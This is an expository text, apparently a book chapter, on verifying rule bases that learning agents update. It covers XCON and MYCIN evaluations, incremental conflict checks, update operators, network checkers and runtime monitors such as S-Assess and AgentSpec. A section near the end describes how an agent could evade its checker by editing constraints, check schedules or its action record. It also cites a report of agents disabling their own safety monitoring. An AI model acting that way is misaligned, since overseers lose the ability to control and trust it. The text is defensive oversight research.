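XCON, also known as R1, planned the assembly of computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes its formal test in late 1979, when it had about 750 rules. Six experts examined its plans for the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two involved details that human planners normally handled. The experts were impressed, and Digital began to use the program.

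From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders XCON processed. The causes were divided fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. If each report concerned one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. People at Digital had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the test.

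McDermott's explanation is that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and Preece also blames the test cases' poor coverage. The 50 most recent orders were real, but nobody had chosen them to cover the unusual combinations that customers might request. The rule base the experts had approved was also no longer in use, because McDermott's group rewrote the program early in 1980. By June it had about 500 rules and some new abilities.

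Another problem would have remained even if the experts had examined more orders. About 20% of orders lacked a necessary component, and XCON added whatever was missing, as its designers intended. But a factory that received an incomplete order built what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use XCON's plan. The plan was technically correct, but the designers had misunderstood what the factory needed. They fixed this by having XCON plan such orders a second time without the parts that depended on missing components.

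MYCIN's evaluation showed that the program could choose drugs from a written summary, but it did not show whether physicians would use it or whether their patients would do better. Yu and colleagues said these questions remained open, along with those of cost and legal responsibility. Preece says MYCIN's practical flaws went undiscovered because the program was not evaluated in the field.

### Laboratory and field validation

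Laboratory validation tests a system in an artificial setting, where researchers can control the cases and compare groups fairly. Field validation tests it where people use it. Buchanan and Shortliffe recommend establishing the quality of the system's decisions first. If users then reject the system, its developers can look for the cause elsewhere, such as in the wording of its questions or the time it takes to use.

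The field test has to measure whether the system achieves its purpose. A program that monitors a satellite may only need to detect faults, but one that advises physicians has to improve their diagnoses, which it can't do if they ignore its advice. The best evidence comes from comparing randomly chosen groups with and without the system. When that is impossible, researchers can take several measurements before and after the system is introduced, which helps to separate its effect from seasonal changes such as a rush of returns after Christmas.

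Using the system can also change the cases it handles. Suppose the shop estimates the cost of R6 from last year's complaints. Once customers learn that complaining gets them a refund, more of them will complain, and the estimate will be too low. A laboratory test with last year's customers can't reveal this.

### What a program can repeat

After a rule update, a program can repeat some of this work by itself, but other parts need people again.

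| Test | What a program can repeat | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Run them and report any changed answer | Supply the right answers, and revise them when the policy changes |
| Related cases | Run each pair and compare the results | State how the answers should be related |
| Malformed input | Introduce errors and look for crashes | Decide how the system should respond |
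| New cases | Generate inputs and run them | Judge whether the answers are right |
| Blind comparison | Shuffle the answers and calculate the scores | Provide rival answers and rate them all |
| Field study | Collect measurements | Use the system long enough to show an effect |

Current medical systems divide the work in much the same way. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes Tucuxi, a program that helps physicians set drug doses. A tool automatically corrupts the input, for instance by removing units of measurement, and checks whether the program crashes. The developers tested the complete system by hand on cases with known results. In *Analytical validation of Exandra* (2025), engineers run automated tests on every new version of a diabetes advice program and generate random patients for it. Medical experts,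 including independent ones appointed by Diabetes Canada, review the program's advice for those patients.

Judging new answers is the slow part of validation. XCON's experts needed about 58 hours for 50 orders, and some evaluators in the second MYCIN study took over a year to return their forms, even though they were paid. An agent could write another rule like R6 long before anyone had finished judging the first. Field studies are even harder to combine with frequent updates. If the rules change every week, several months of measurements cover many different rule bases, and nobody can tell which one caused the result.

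## Can a check be limited to what an update changed?

The shop withdraws R6, which leaves the agent with the repaired rules R1 (damaged → faulty), R2 (faulty → refund) and R4 (final_sale ∧ ¬damaged → no_refund). They contain no conflict and no redundancy. Then the shop repays several customers whose parcels came late, and the agent draws its own lesson from those cases:

- R5: late → faulty

Once somebody has listed "late" as a finding, R5 passes the integrity check. It also passes every pairwise check. R1 has the same consequent, but neither rule's antecedent contains the other's. R2 and R4 have different consequents from R5, and nobody has declared either one incompatible with "faulty".

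The labels reveal a conflict, and a program can find it without recalculating all of them. R5 concludes "faulty", so the label of "faulty" changes. R2 uses "faulty" to conclude "refund", so the label of "refund" changes too. R4, which concludes "no_refund", uses neither, so the label of "no_refund" doesn't change.

| Conclusion | Label before R5 | Label after R5 |
|---|---|---|
| faulty | {damaged} | {damaged}, {late} |
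| refund | {damaged} | {damaged}, {late} |
| no_refund | {final_sale, ¬damaged} | Unchanged |

The program also has less to compare. The previous check established that {damaged} cannot occur together with {final_sale, ¬damaged}, so the program only has to check the new set, {late}. Merging it with the label of "no_refund" gives {late, final_sale, ¬damaged}. If an undamaged item from a final sale arrives late, the agent will both grant and refuse the refund.

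### Following the dependencies

The same procedure works for larger rule bases. The program keeps a graph with a link from each condition of a rule to its consequent, and after an update it takes four steps:

1. Add the changed rule's links to the graph, or remove them.
2. Follow the links forward from the rule's consequent and mark every conclusion they reach. If they lead back to the rule's own antecedent, the update has created a loop.
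3. Recalculate the labels of the marked conclusions, in order of level.
4. Compare labels again for every impermissible set that contains a marked conclusion, and repeat the redundancy test for the rules that lead to marked conclusions.

Most of the saving can come from the last step. Suppose x and y exclude each other, and an added rule gives x some new input sets, Δ(x), and y some new ones, Δ(y). If L is the old label and L′ the new one, the program only has to merge these pairs:

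(Δ(x) × L′(y)) ∪ (L(x) × Δ(y))

If each label had 1,000 input sets and the update adds ten to x, that makes 10,000 pairs. Comparing everything again would take 1,010,000.

This shortcut is reliable only if the previous check found every fault. Bry, Manthey and Martens, in *Integrity Verification in Knowledge Bases*, analyse similar methods for verifying constraints after an update, all of which rely on the constraints having held beforehand. Suppose the shop had never checked its original four rules, in which R4 refused refunds on all final sales. An incremental check of R5 would report the conflict over late items from a final sale, but it would skip the older conflict over damaged ones. A fault that the first check misses, perhaps because it ran out of time, can stay hidden through any number of incremental checks.

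The idea is nearly as old as the checking tools. Ginsberg wrote KB-Reducer partly to check rule bases during maintenance in the field, and Preece notes that once it has calculated the labels, it should only need to redo those affected by an addition. Preece points to COVER as one way to do the partial rechecks that Boeing's developers wanted, presumably because its users can choose which conclusions to check. After R5, the shop would choose "refund" and "no_refund". The conference paper *Incremental Verification of Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Meseguer, 1992) is devoted to the problem.

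How much work an incremental check saves depends on where the new rule sits. *ZodiacEdge* (2023) describes a Datalog engine that uses a dependency graph to keep its conclusions current when people add or delete rules. Like an incremental check, the engine has to determine how far a change spreads, although it does not look for conflicts. Its method is most efficient for rules near the end of a dependency chain, where little else depends on them. In its developers' experience at the energy company ENGIE, the rules that people add or delete usually depend on the original ones. An incremental check would save less work for R5, because R5 changes what "faulty" covers and so affects every rule that uses the word.

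An incremental check can also be large when the new rule is short. The agent in the earlier example approves a large refund after establishing ten things, and it has three rules for establishing each, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 input sets lead to approval. Adding a fourth rule, with a single condition, for one of the ten creates 3⁹ = 19,683 more. An incremental check generates only those, which are a quarter of the new total.

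### Why deletions and exceptions are harder

Edits and deletions need more care than additions. In work on analysing logic programs, Stuckey and co-authors give separate algorithms for additions, deletions and arbitrary changes.

Suppose the shop accepts R5 and changes the exception in R4 from ¬damaged to ¬faulty, so that the agent no longer refuses refunds on late items. Suppose it also keeps R3 (damaged ∧ receipt → refund) as a shortcut. These five rules do not conflict. Then the agent deletes R1, perhaps because customers have been damaging goods themselves.

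| Conclusion | Label before the deletion | Label after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| faulty | {damaged}, {late} | {late} |
| refund | {damaged}, {late} | {late}, {damaged, receipt} |
| no_refund | {final_sale, ¬damaged, ¬late} | {final_sale, ¬late} |

The label of "refund" loses {damaged} and gains {damaged, receipt}. R3 had always produced the larger set, but the program had discarded it because {damaged} made the receipt unnecessary. KB-Reducer records which rules contributed to each label, so a program can tell that {damaged} came from R1 and delete it. But deleting it does not restore the discarded set. To recover that set, the program has to recompute the label from the remaining rules or store every set it discards.

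Because of the exception in R4, deleting R1 also makes R4 refuse more items, since fewer now count as faulty. A damaged item with a receipt, delivered on time from a final sale, gets a refund through R3 and a refusal through R4. A program that had only crossed out {damaged} would compare {late} with {final_sale, ¬late} and report no conflict.

If no rule has a negated conclusion among its conditions, adding a rule can create a conflict but not a gap, and deleting one can create a gap but not a conflict. With negated conditions, either kind of update can create either problem. Here a deletion has created a conflict, and an addition can also create a gap. If R2 grants refunds only when there is no fraud, a new rule that treats repeat claims as fraud can leave some customers without an answer. Step 2 of the procedure therefore has to follow links through negated conditions as well.

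A program can treat an edit as a deletion followed by an addition. When priorities change, it has to recheck everything that depends on any rule whose exceptions have changed.

### Two updates that clash only together

This example starts with R1, R2 and the version of R4 that refuses refunds on final sales unless the item is faulty. Two updates are waiting for approval. One adds R5, and the other changes R4's exception from ¬faulty back to ¬damaged because the agent finds that wording simpler.

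Each change is harmless alone. If the shop adds only R5, late items count as faulty and R4 does not apply to them. If it changes only R4, the results stay the same, because without R5 an item is faulty only when it is damaged. With both changes, the rules both grant and refuse a refund for an undamaged final-sale item that arrives late.

If two programs check these updates at the same time against the current rules, both pass and the shop ends up with conflicting rules. This can easily happen when several agents share a rule base, or when one agent proposes several lessons after a day's work. Testing every combination of ten waiting updates would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. Ten checks are enough if the updates are adopted one at a time and each is checked against a rule base that includes those already adopted.

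The check then rejects whichever update the shop tries to adopt second, R5 or the change to R4. The rejection doesn't show that the second update is the mistaken one.

### Checking network rules as they change

Computer networks give the clearest evidence that a program can recheck a large rule base quickly enough to stop a bad update. A network switch forwards each packet of data by matching the packet's header, which includes the destination address, against a list of rules with priorities. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller sends these rules to the switches and constantly changes them. A bad combination of rules can send packets in a loop, drop them, or let them reach a machine they should never reach.

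Earlier checkers took seconds to hours to check a whole network. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013), in *VeriFlow*, put a checker between the controller and the switches, where it can examine every rule before it takes effect. The checker groups packets into classes so that every switch treats all packets in a class the same way. Suppose the network has one rule for addresses beginning with 11.1 and another for those beginning with 12.1, and the controller adds a rule for all addresses beginning with 11. The new rule overlaps only with the first. VeriFlow divides the addresses under 11 into three classes: those below 11.1, those in 11.1 and those above it. It traces each class's route through the network to look for forbidden results such as loops, and does not recheck the addresses under 12.1.

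Khurshid and colleagues simulated a network of 172 routers, loaded it with 5 million recorded routing entries and replayed 90,000 routing updates. VeriFlow took 0.38 milliseconds per change on average and less than one millisecond for 97.8% of changes. Looking for loops and lost packets took only 0.01 milliseconds of that average. VeriFlow spent the rest finding the affected classes and tracing their routes, so checking a few more properties would add little time.

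It is fast because most updates affect few classes of packets, with 94.5% affecting only one and 99.1% affecting fewer than ten. The slowest check took 159.2 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 classes. Broken links took much longer to check. When the researchers removed each of 381 links in turn, 254 removals affected more than 1,000 classes, and the check took 1.15 seconds on average and 4.05 seconds at most.

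For such large changes, Khurshid and colleagues suggest letting the new rules take effect while the check runs, then removing any that turn out to be faulty. They also say that an unusually large number of affected classes may justify an alarm before the check finishes. Similarly, if a one-line rule from a shop's agent changes the labels of half the conclusions in the rule base, a person should probably look at it, whatever the check finds.

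*Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis* introduces NetPlumber, which is also fast and keeps a dependency graph between rules, much like the one described above. On Google's network and two others, it took 50 to 500 microseconds on average to check a typical update against one policy. Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad (2017), in *Delta-net*, later brought the average down to about 40 microseconds in tests with several hundred million rules. Their program maintains a single graph of all the traffic and changes only the affected parts, whereas VeriFlow builds new graphs for the affected classes each time.

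Delta-net relies on each rule matching a continuous range of addresses. The ends of these ranges divide the addresses into separate intervals. For example, a rule for addresses 0 to 15 and another for 10 and 11 give three intervals: 0 to 9, 10 to 11, and 12 to 15. A new rule's range has two ends, so it can add at most two intervals. Horn and colleagues note that checking which packets can reach which machines takes polynomial time for rules like these but is NP-hard for general rules, meaning no known method is fast in every case. An agent's rules aren't guaranteed to have this structure. In the refund example above, one new rule added 19,683 input sets.

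The comparison has other limits. A packet has the same header fields before and after an update, but an agent can invent a finding that nobody has declared or a second name for an old conclusion. A loop is a fault in almost any network, while "refund" and "no_refund" exclude each other only because the shop has declared that they do. VeriFlow can check only properties that it can test on the affected classes alone. If the shop required that no more than 5% of returns end in a refund, checking only the cases that R5 changes could not show whether the agent still complied.

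Even in networks, checking single updates quickly is not always enough. *EPVerifier* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes "update storms", in which one event sets off many rule changes within a short time. At VeriFlow's average speed, checking a million changes would take more than six minutes. Verification in general has not become routine either. Krentsel and colleagues (2025) surveyed network engineers and interviewed ten more. Most knew of verification tools, chiefly ones that check a network's configuration, but only a handful had made meaningful use of them in production.

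VeriFlow is a separate program that checks every rule the network controller sends, so the people who run the network do not have to inspect or trust the controller. The same arrangement would work for a language model that writes rules, provided that the model cannot bypass the checker or edit the properties that the checker tests.

### Testing each new rule against old cases

The methods described so far compare rules with one another. The ripple-down rules method instead checks each new rule against past cases, a form of incremental validation. Paul Compton's group in Sydney developed it in the 1980s after struggling to maintain a medical expert system, and pathology laboratories later used it routinely to write comments on test results. The pathologists added the rules themselves while the system was in service.

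An expert adds a rule only when the system gets a case wrong, and the program stores that case with the rule. In the simplest version, every rule has two exits, one to the rule to try next if its antecedent holds and one to the rule to try next if it doesn't. The last rule whose antecedent held gives the answer. When that answer is wrong, the expert adds the correction at the end of the path that the case followed. Only cases that follow the same path can reach the correction, so it can't disturb the rest of the rule base.

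The expert also has to make sure that the correction does not change the conclusion for the case that prompted the older rule. The program shows how that case differs from the new one, and the expert picks at least one difference as a condition. In later versions, which can give several conclusions for one case, the program runs the new rule on every stored case it could affect. If a conclusion would change, the expert either adds a condition or accepts the new conclusion. Nobody edits or deletes an old rule, which avoids the trouble with deletions described above but means that the rule base only grows.

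Suppose the shop has stored a case in which the manager refused a refund for a returned final-sale item that was undamaged and delivered on time. After a late delivery from an ordinary sale, the agent proposes the rule late → refund. The item in the stored case wasn't late, so the new rule doesn't change that case's answer, and the rule passes. But it still conflicts with R4 on late items from final sales, as a comparison of labels would show.

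The results are reversed for R6, the rule that refunds complaints about ordinary purchases. Checking the labels reveals nothing wrong, but if the shop has stored a case in which a customer complained about a colour and got no refund, running R6 on it immediately gives the wrong answer. Stored cases record what the shop wants, but only for situations that have already come up, whereas labels cover every permissible input set.

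In a pathology laboratory, an expert decides what the right comment would have been. If an agent decides this itself and stores the result, any mistake becomes part of the standard that later rules are tested against, and the test will then reject the rule that would have corrected it.

### Letting the newer rule win

Once a check has found a conflict, some rule has to give way. Logicians have developed operators that make this choice automatically. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* defines what it means to insert a rule R into a rule base P. The result, P′, must be consistent and must satisfy

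{R} ⊆ P′ ⊆ P ∪ {R},

so it contains the new rule and otherwise only old ones. It must also change P as little as possible.

If "consistent" means free of conflict for every permissible input set, inserting R5 into a rule base of R1, R2 and R4 creates a conflict among R5, R2 and R4, so dropping R1 does not help. The agent can drop R4, after which it never refuses a refund, or R2, after which it never grants one. The shop would want neither result, but both satisfy the definition because they keep R5, as it requires, and lose only one rule each.

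Most operators designed for rules leave more of the older rules intact. Slota and Leite (2017), in *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates*, explain that many follow a principle called causal rejection, under which a newer rule overrides an older one only if it directly contradicts it. Their own operators treat a rule as the set of situations that comply with it. An update adds further situations, called exceptions, to the older rules' sets. This weakens the older rules, which now allow some situations they used to rule out but still apply in all others.

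Suppose the agent adds late → refund, and the shop writes "no_refund" as the negation of "refund" so that the two rules contradict each other directly. In effect, causal rejection turns R4 into

final_sale ∧ ¬damaged ∧ ¬late → no_refund.

The agent still refuses refunds on undamaged final-sale items that arrived on time. Slota and Leite criticise cruder methods that discard a rule permanently, because the rule cannot take effect again when the reason for suppressing it no longer holds. With causal rejection, R4 applies in full again if a later update overrides the rule about lateness.

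R5 shows a limit of this principle. Its conclusion is "faulty", and no older rule has the conclusion "not faulty" for a late item, so R5 contradicts nothing directly. The conflict is between R2 and R4. If the shop introduced those two at the same time, neither is newer, and causal rejection does not resolve the conflict. An operator of this kind therefore cannot replace the comparison of labels.

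The wording of the rules also matters, even between versions that look interchangeable. Slota and Leite give an abstract example that can be adapted to the shop. One agent stores two facts about a return, "faulty" and "refund". Another stores the fact "faulty" and the rule faulty → refund. The two are strongly equivalent, which means they give the same results whatever rules somebody adds to both. Then an inspector reports that the item is not faulty, and this update overrides the old fact. The first agent still grants the refund because it stored "refund" as a separate fact, while the second doesn't because its rule no longer applies. An agent that tidies its rules into an equivalent form can therefore change what later updates will do, even though a check of the tidied version finds no difference.

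All these methods favour the newer rule by design. The first of the standard conditions that Slota and Leite list for updating a knowledge base is

B ⋄ U ⊨ U,

where B is the old knowledge base, U is the update and B ⋄ U is the result. Whatever the update states holds afterwards. Another condition requires the result to be consistent if B and U each were. Together they guarantee that a consistent update always succeeds, and they do so for a foolish update as readily as for a sensible one.

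If the shop reverses the order, starting with late → refund and adding R4 later, the rule about lateness gets the exception, and customers with late items from a final sale get no refund. The two rules are the same as before and both results are free of conflict, but these customers get opposite answers depending on the order.

Eiter, Fink and colleagues reviewed such operators in *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents*, for agents whose rules determine their beliefs and actions, and concluded that the available methods did not meet all the agents' needs. One difficulty is that a rule learned from experience can have two very different origins. Slota and Leite describe the usual distinction between an update, which records that the world has changed, and a revision, which adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. If the shop has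 started to repay customers for late deliveries, R4 is out of date and should yield to the new rule. If the agent has mistaken a few goodwill payments for a policy, R4 is still right and the new rule should be removed. The new rule reads the same in both cases, so the agent has to ask the shop whether its policy has changed.

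## What can a repeated check not settle?

Incremental checks save time, but some questions may be beyond any check of the rules. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) claims that when an agent learns new rules, some of its properties may be "difficult or even impossible to fully check". This would apply whether people check the agent only once, before it starts work, or again each time it learns something.

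The claim is about model checking and theorem proving, the main ways to verify an agent's behaviour in advance, not programs like KB-Reducer or COVER. Costantini does not prove it or list the properties in question, and leaves it to future work to determine what people can verify in advance and what they can check only while the agent runs. The answer depends on the kind of property.

### Faults within the rules

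The claim does not hold for conflicts and redundancies in a finite rule base without variables. Each version of the rule base is a finite list of rules, so a program can decide whether it contains a conflict. If the original version passes this check, and every later version must pass before it replaces the one in use, the agent never works with conflicting rules, and nobody has to predict what it will learn.

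The check may still take too long, as with the lamp and its 40 switches, and some questions about recursive rules are undecidable. Restricting the rule language deals with both problems. The shop can forbid recursion and limit how many conditions a rule may have, how many rules may reach the same conclusion and how long a chain may be. A program rejects any update that breaks these restrictions. This reduces what the agent can learn but lets the program check all of it.

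The agent's decisions can conflict across versions even if every version passes. Suppose P₃ includes a rule that late items count as faulty, and on Monday the agent promises a refund for an undamaged final-sale item that arrived late. That night it deletes the rule, producing P₄, and on Tuesday it refuses the same refund. Each version is free of conflicts because it gives one answer to every case, but the customer has received contradictory answers. A check that examines one version at a time cannot detect this. The shop needs to check a property that covers the agent's behaviour over time, such as "the agent never refuses a refund that it has promised".

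### Behaviour over time in an open world

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini (2012) distinguishes two kinds of property that involve time. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, such as the refusal of a promised refund, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as every customer getting an answer.

A model checker can in principle test both by searching every state that the agent and its surroundings can reach. But somebody first has to translate the agent into the model checker's language, usually at least partly by hand, and nothing guarantees that the translated agent behaves like the original. The number of states also grows very quickly (state explosion). If each open return can be at one of five stages, ten returns have about 9.8 million combined states (5¹⁰) and twenty have about 95 trillion. Costantini points out that agents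 that learn and modify themselves are especially hard to describe with a fixed, finite set of states.

The translation is the easier of these obstacles to remove. Researchers have automated it for part of AgentSpeak, a language for programming agents, so that the model checkers SPIN and Java PathFinder can process the result. If an agent writes its rules only in such a language, a program can translate them again after every update.

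State explosion matters less when a proof can cover all the states at once. Costantini describes a resource that must never fall below a certain level while others replenish and consume it. Supplies and withdrawals can come in any order and any amount, so there are unlimited possible situations, and Costantini concludes that static methods "appear hardly applicable".

But a short proof is enough if the rules contain the right condition. Suppose the agent pays refunds out of a fund that must always hold at least $500. Let V be the balance and Q the amount of the next refund. If the agent can pay only when

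V − Q ≥ 500,

then every payment leaves at least $500, and deposits only raise the balance. A fund that starts with $500 or more therefore stays at that level through any sequence of deposits and refunds. Rushby and Crow's weak verification uses the same kind of proof. When the agent learns another rule that pays out money, a program only has to confirm that the new rule includes the condition.

The proof assumes that nobody else takes money from the fund. If the bank charges a fee or the manager withdraws cash, the balance can fall below $500 even though the agent follows its rules. Costantini also considers open systems, which other agents can join or leave at any time, so nobody can list everything that may happen. A model checker can allow for this by assuming that any outside event is possible, but then it will correctly report that the balance may fall below $500. Proving anything more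 useful requires an assumption about the outside world, and people can check whether it still holds only by observing the system in use.

Liveness properties often depend even more on others. If a manager has to approve large refunds, the agent's rules cannot guarantee an answer within 14 days, because the manager may be away. Costantini's claim holds for properties like this one, but it would hold equally for an agent that never learned. Learning makes the problem worse because people have to revise the model and repeat the proof, but the main difficulty comes from the open world.

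### Words that no declaration mentions

A conflict check can pass every version from P₁ to P₁₀₀ without detecting that "reimburse" clashes with "no_refund", because no declaration relates the two.

A fixed vocabulary prevents this. The shop lists every permitted finding and conclusion, and the integrity check rejects any rule that uses another term. If the agent needs a new term, it must request one, and a person then declares the term's synonyms and the terms it excludes. Adding a term to a vocabulary of 50 means deciding, for each of the 50 existing terms, whether it and the new one can both be true at once. Most of these decisions are obvious, but the work can add up if the agent often requests new terms.

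The restriction also limits what the agent can learn. When a manufacturer recalls a product, the agent cannot write a rule about recalls until somebody approves the term.

Even with a fixed vocabulary, the agent can change what an approved word means. Once the shop has listed "late" as a finding, the agent can add the rule late → faulty using only permitted terms. If another rule sends faulty goods to the repair workshop, the agent will then send intact parcels there because they arrived late. The shop could expose the mistake by declaring that an item cannot be both faulty and in working order, but somebody would have to think of that first.

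### Anomalies that need a decision

After every update, a program can report that R3 is redundant, but repeating the check can't determine whether R3 is a leftover, a deliberate shortcut or the only sign that R2 lacks a condition.

The shop can at least avoid answering this question at every check. If the manager decides that R3 is a deliberate shortcut, the program can store that decision with the rules it depends on, R1 and R2, and not flag R3 again until one of them changes. If somebody later adds an inspection to R1, the program flags R3 again, before customers with receipts can bypass the inspection. Most checks can then run without a person, but a person still has to review new anomalies and reopened decisions.

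Sometimes people know what they want but cannot put it into words. In *S-Assess*, Wallace (2005) gives the example of TacAir-Soar, a project to build agents that fly simulated military aircraft in exercises for human pilots. The agents had to behave like expert pilots, but the best specification of that behaviour existed only in the experts' minds, and the experts were not necessarily good at explaining their reasoning.

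Wallace suggests inferring a simple specification from observations of experts at work. It would record which actions serve each goal, whether they are always necessary, and in what order they occur. A program could then check the agent against this record after every update. But if no expert faced an engine fire during the observations, the record contains nothing about engine fires.

### When the agent can edit the check

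An agent can pass a conflict check by shortening its list of impermissible sets, so the list needs protection. The schedule of checks and the record of the agent's past actions need protection too. The agent could leave every constraint in place but reduce the checks to once a year, or it could alter the record so that a refund it refused no longer appears to have been promised.

Some designs leave the constraints or the checker's data within the agent's reach. Costantini treats the constraints as a separate "check layer", but the designer can write them inside the agent's own program. Wallace's checker, S-Assess, shares its working memory with the agent, so designers have to make sure that the agent never overwrites the checker's data. Wallace expected this to be trivial for most agents. It is harder when an agent writes its own rules, because a new rule might overwrite the data by accident.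 In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The best defence is to keep the constraints, the checking program, its schedule and its records where the agent can't change them. Wallace planned something similar, a read-only interface between the checker and the agent's memory. The agent can propose a rule update and read the result, but a separate program applies the update. This mostly requires access control, and doesn't require a proof about every piece of code the agent writes. But an agent that can run commands on the same computer may get around the restrictions, so it is safer to run the checker under a separate account or on another machine.

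With this protection, a repeated check of the rules can be reliable again. The shop then has to update the constraints itself when its policy changes, because the agent no longer can.

### Costantini's remedy

Costantini proposes that agents also check themselves while they work. At stage i, the agent has a program Pᵢ, a set of conclusions Mᵢ that follow from it, and a history Hᵢ of the events it has perceived and its own actions. When the agent learns or deletes a rule, Pᵢ becomes Pᵢ₊₁. The constraints apply to the whole sequence of stages, so they can cover a promise the agent made under an earlier version of its rules.

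Some of the checks are meta-rules, which decide whether the agent may carry out an action proposed by its ordinary rules. A "solve" rule sets the conditions for allowing an action, and a "solve_not" rule sets those for blocking it. The agent acts only if the "solve" rule succeeds, where one exists, and no "solve_not" rule succeeds. The conditions can depend on the context and the agent's role. In Costantini's example, a player may shoot an enemy in a video game, but not if small children are watching, while a citizen who meets a real criminal may shout or call the police.

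The agent needs approval only for actions that have a "solve" rule, so deleting the "solve" rule for refunds would let it pay them without approval. A safer design would block any action that has no approval rule.

Other checks are constraints on what must be true over a period of time. Costantini writes them in an interval temporal logic, a notation for saying that something must always, never or eventually hold between two points in time. The designer also chooses how often the agent checks each constraint and what it does after a violation. In Costantini's notation, the constraint on the refund fund could be:

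ALWAYS(9:00, 17:00; 10 min) balance ≥ 500 ÷ block_refunds

Between 9:00 and 17:00, the agent checks every ten minutes that the fund holds at least $500. The part after the ÷ sign is the repair action, which here stops all refunds if the check fails. Suppose the agent has learned a rule that pays refunds without looking at the balance:

| Time | Event | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Check | $620 | Passes |
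| 10:03 | Agent pays a $150 refund | $470 | Nobody notices |
| 10:10 | Check | $470 | Fails, and the agent stops paying refunds |

The fund has been short for seven minutes by the time the agent reacts. If somebody deposits $100 at 10:07, the balance is $570 at the 10:10 check, and the violation goes unnoticed. Costantini acknowledges that periodic checks can miss violations and suggests checking more often or setting a more cautious threshold. If the agent can refund at most $300 in ten minutes, a threshold of $800 prevents refunds alone from taking the balance below $500. Where possible, it is better to test the balance before every payment, so that the agent never makes one that would cause a shortage. The periodic check is still useful for withdrawals that the agent does not control.

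A constraint can also depend on past and future events. Costantini describes a robot whose battery should not run low for six hours after a recharge. If it runs low sooner during normal work, the robot warns the user of a possible fault. If the robot has had much more work than usual, for instance because a pipe has burst, the constraint no longer applies and the robot recharges.

In the earlier version of the framework, a repair may add or remove some of the agent's rules. Like any other rule update, such a repair can introduce a conflict, so the agent should run the usual static check before adopting it.

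### The queue experiment

Costantini tested the overhead of this approach in DALI, an agent language built on the logic programming language Prolog. The agent managed a queue that was never supposed to contain the same request twice. One version of the program used DALI's records of past actions, and the other stored the queue as an ordinary Prolog list. Each test added up to 500 elements and then removed them.

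Plain Prolog was slightly faster with few elements, but DALI was faster with more, even though it runs on Prolog. Costantini concludes that the constraints add an acceptable amount of computation and can be more efficient than a solution written specially for the task.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The agent learned no rules, and the test left out the frequency of checks because it would have been hard to reproduce in plain Prolog. Costantini knew of no rival tool to include in the comparison. Like the Prolog program, the published DALI program looks for a duplicate each time it adds an element, rather than running the constraint as a separate, periodic check.

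Other differences between the two programs could explain the result. The Prolog program prints the whole queue after each successful addition or removal, which takes longer as the queue grows, and the published DALI program has no such step. Both programs draw their elements at random from at most 300 different numbers, so a queue without duplicates could never have held 500 elements. The experiment suggests that DALI's records can manage a queue quickly, but it gives little evidence about the overhead of monitoring an agent that rewrites its rules.

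Costantini gives a more informative estimate of how long the checks take. In each round, the agent must retrieve every constraint, decide whether it applies, evaluate it and determine whether it has failed or lapsed. If each step has a fixed maximum time, the maximum total time grows in proportion to the number of constraints, whereas a single new rule can make a chain check far slower. Costantini still advises keeping the number of constraints low and matching the frequency of checks to how quickly the agent's surroundings change.

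### Inside or outside the agent

Wallace compares monitors that are part of the agent with monitors that run separately. A separate monitor can ask the agent for its plan in advance, but this is useless if the agent doesn't cooperate. It can also watch what the agent does, but it detects a bad action only after the agent has taken it. It may miss faulty reasoning that leads to no visible action, and the agent may act unseen. But it can watch several agents together, for example to make sure that no two refund the same item.

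A monitor inside the agent can inspect the options the agent is considering and reject one before the agent chooses it. S-Assess does this with 62 rules for agents built with Soar, a system for writing rule-based agents. After the agent has ranked its possible next steps, S-Assess compares each one with a model of permitted goals, actions and sequences, and removes those that do not fit. The agent then chooses the best of the remaining steps. If none remains, S-Assess signals an exception, and the designer has to decide what happens next. The agent could do nothing, look for other options or ask a person.

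Wallace tested S-Assess on a simulated agent that had to get, prepare and eat food, using six actions. The agent's own rules allowed it to take them in any order, so it might preheat the oven repeatedly. Wallace wrote six models of correct behaviour and ran the agent 50 times with each. The agent complied in all 300 runs. This shows that the filter works on a small task when somebody has specified the correct behaviour. The test did not involve an agent that might change the filter.

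A monitor for a language-model agent can sit in the software between the model and its tools. There it can inspect a proposed action before the action runs, without relying on a separate plan from the model. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind that can intervene before an action, after the agent has observed the result, and when the agent finishes its task.

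An AgentSpec rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. The shop could write a rule that runs before every refund and requires a person's approval if the item is undamaged and from a final sale. The monitor can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or show the model which rule it violated and let it choose another action.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write and run code, handle household objects or drive cars. They wrote one set of rules by hand and had OpenAI's o1, a language model, write another.

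| Agent | Result with hand-written rules | Result with o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | Caught 87% of risky cases |
| Household objects | Prevented all hazardous tasks in ten categories | Caught 71% of hazards |
| Driving | Prevented violations in all eight scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight scenarios |

The first figure needs some explanation. In two of the 25 categories of risky code, the rules flagged none of the agent's 58 programs, but on inspection these programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of the 333 to run because they were harmless. A monitor that simply stopped every flagged program would have blocked those too. (For o1's household rules,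 the paper is inconsistent. Its summary gives 71% as the share of hazards caught and 96% as the precision, but one of its tables gives 96% as the share caught.)

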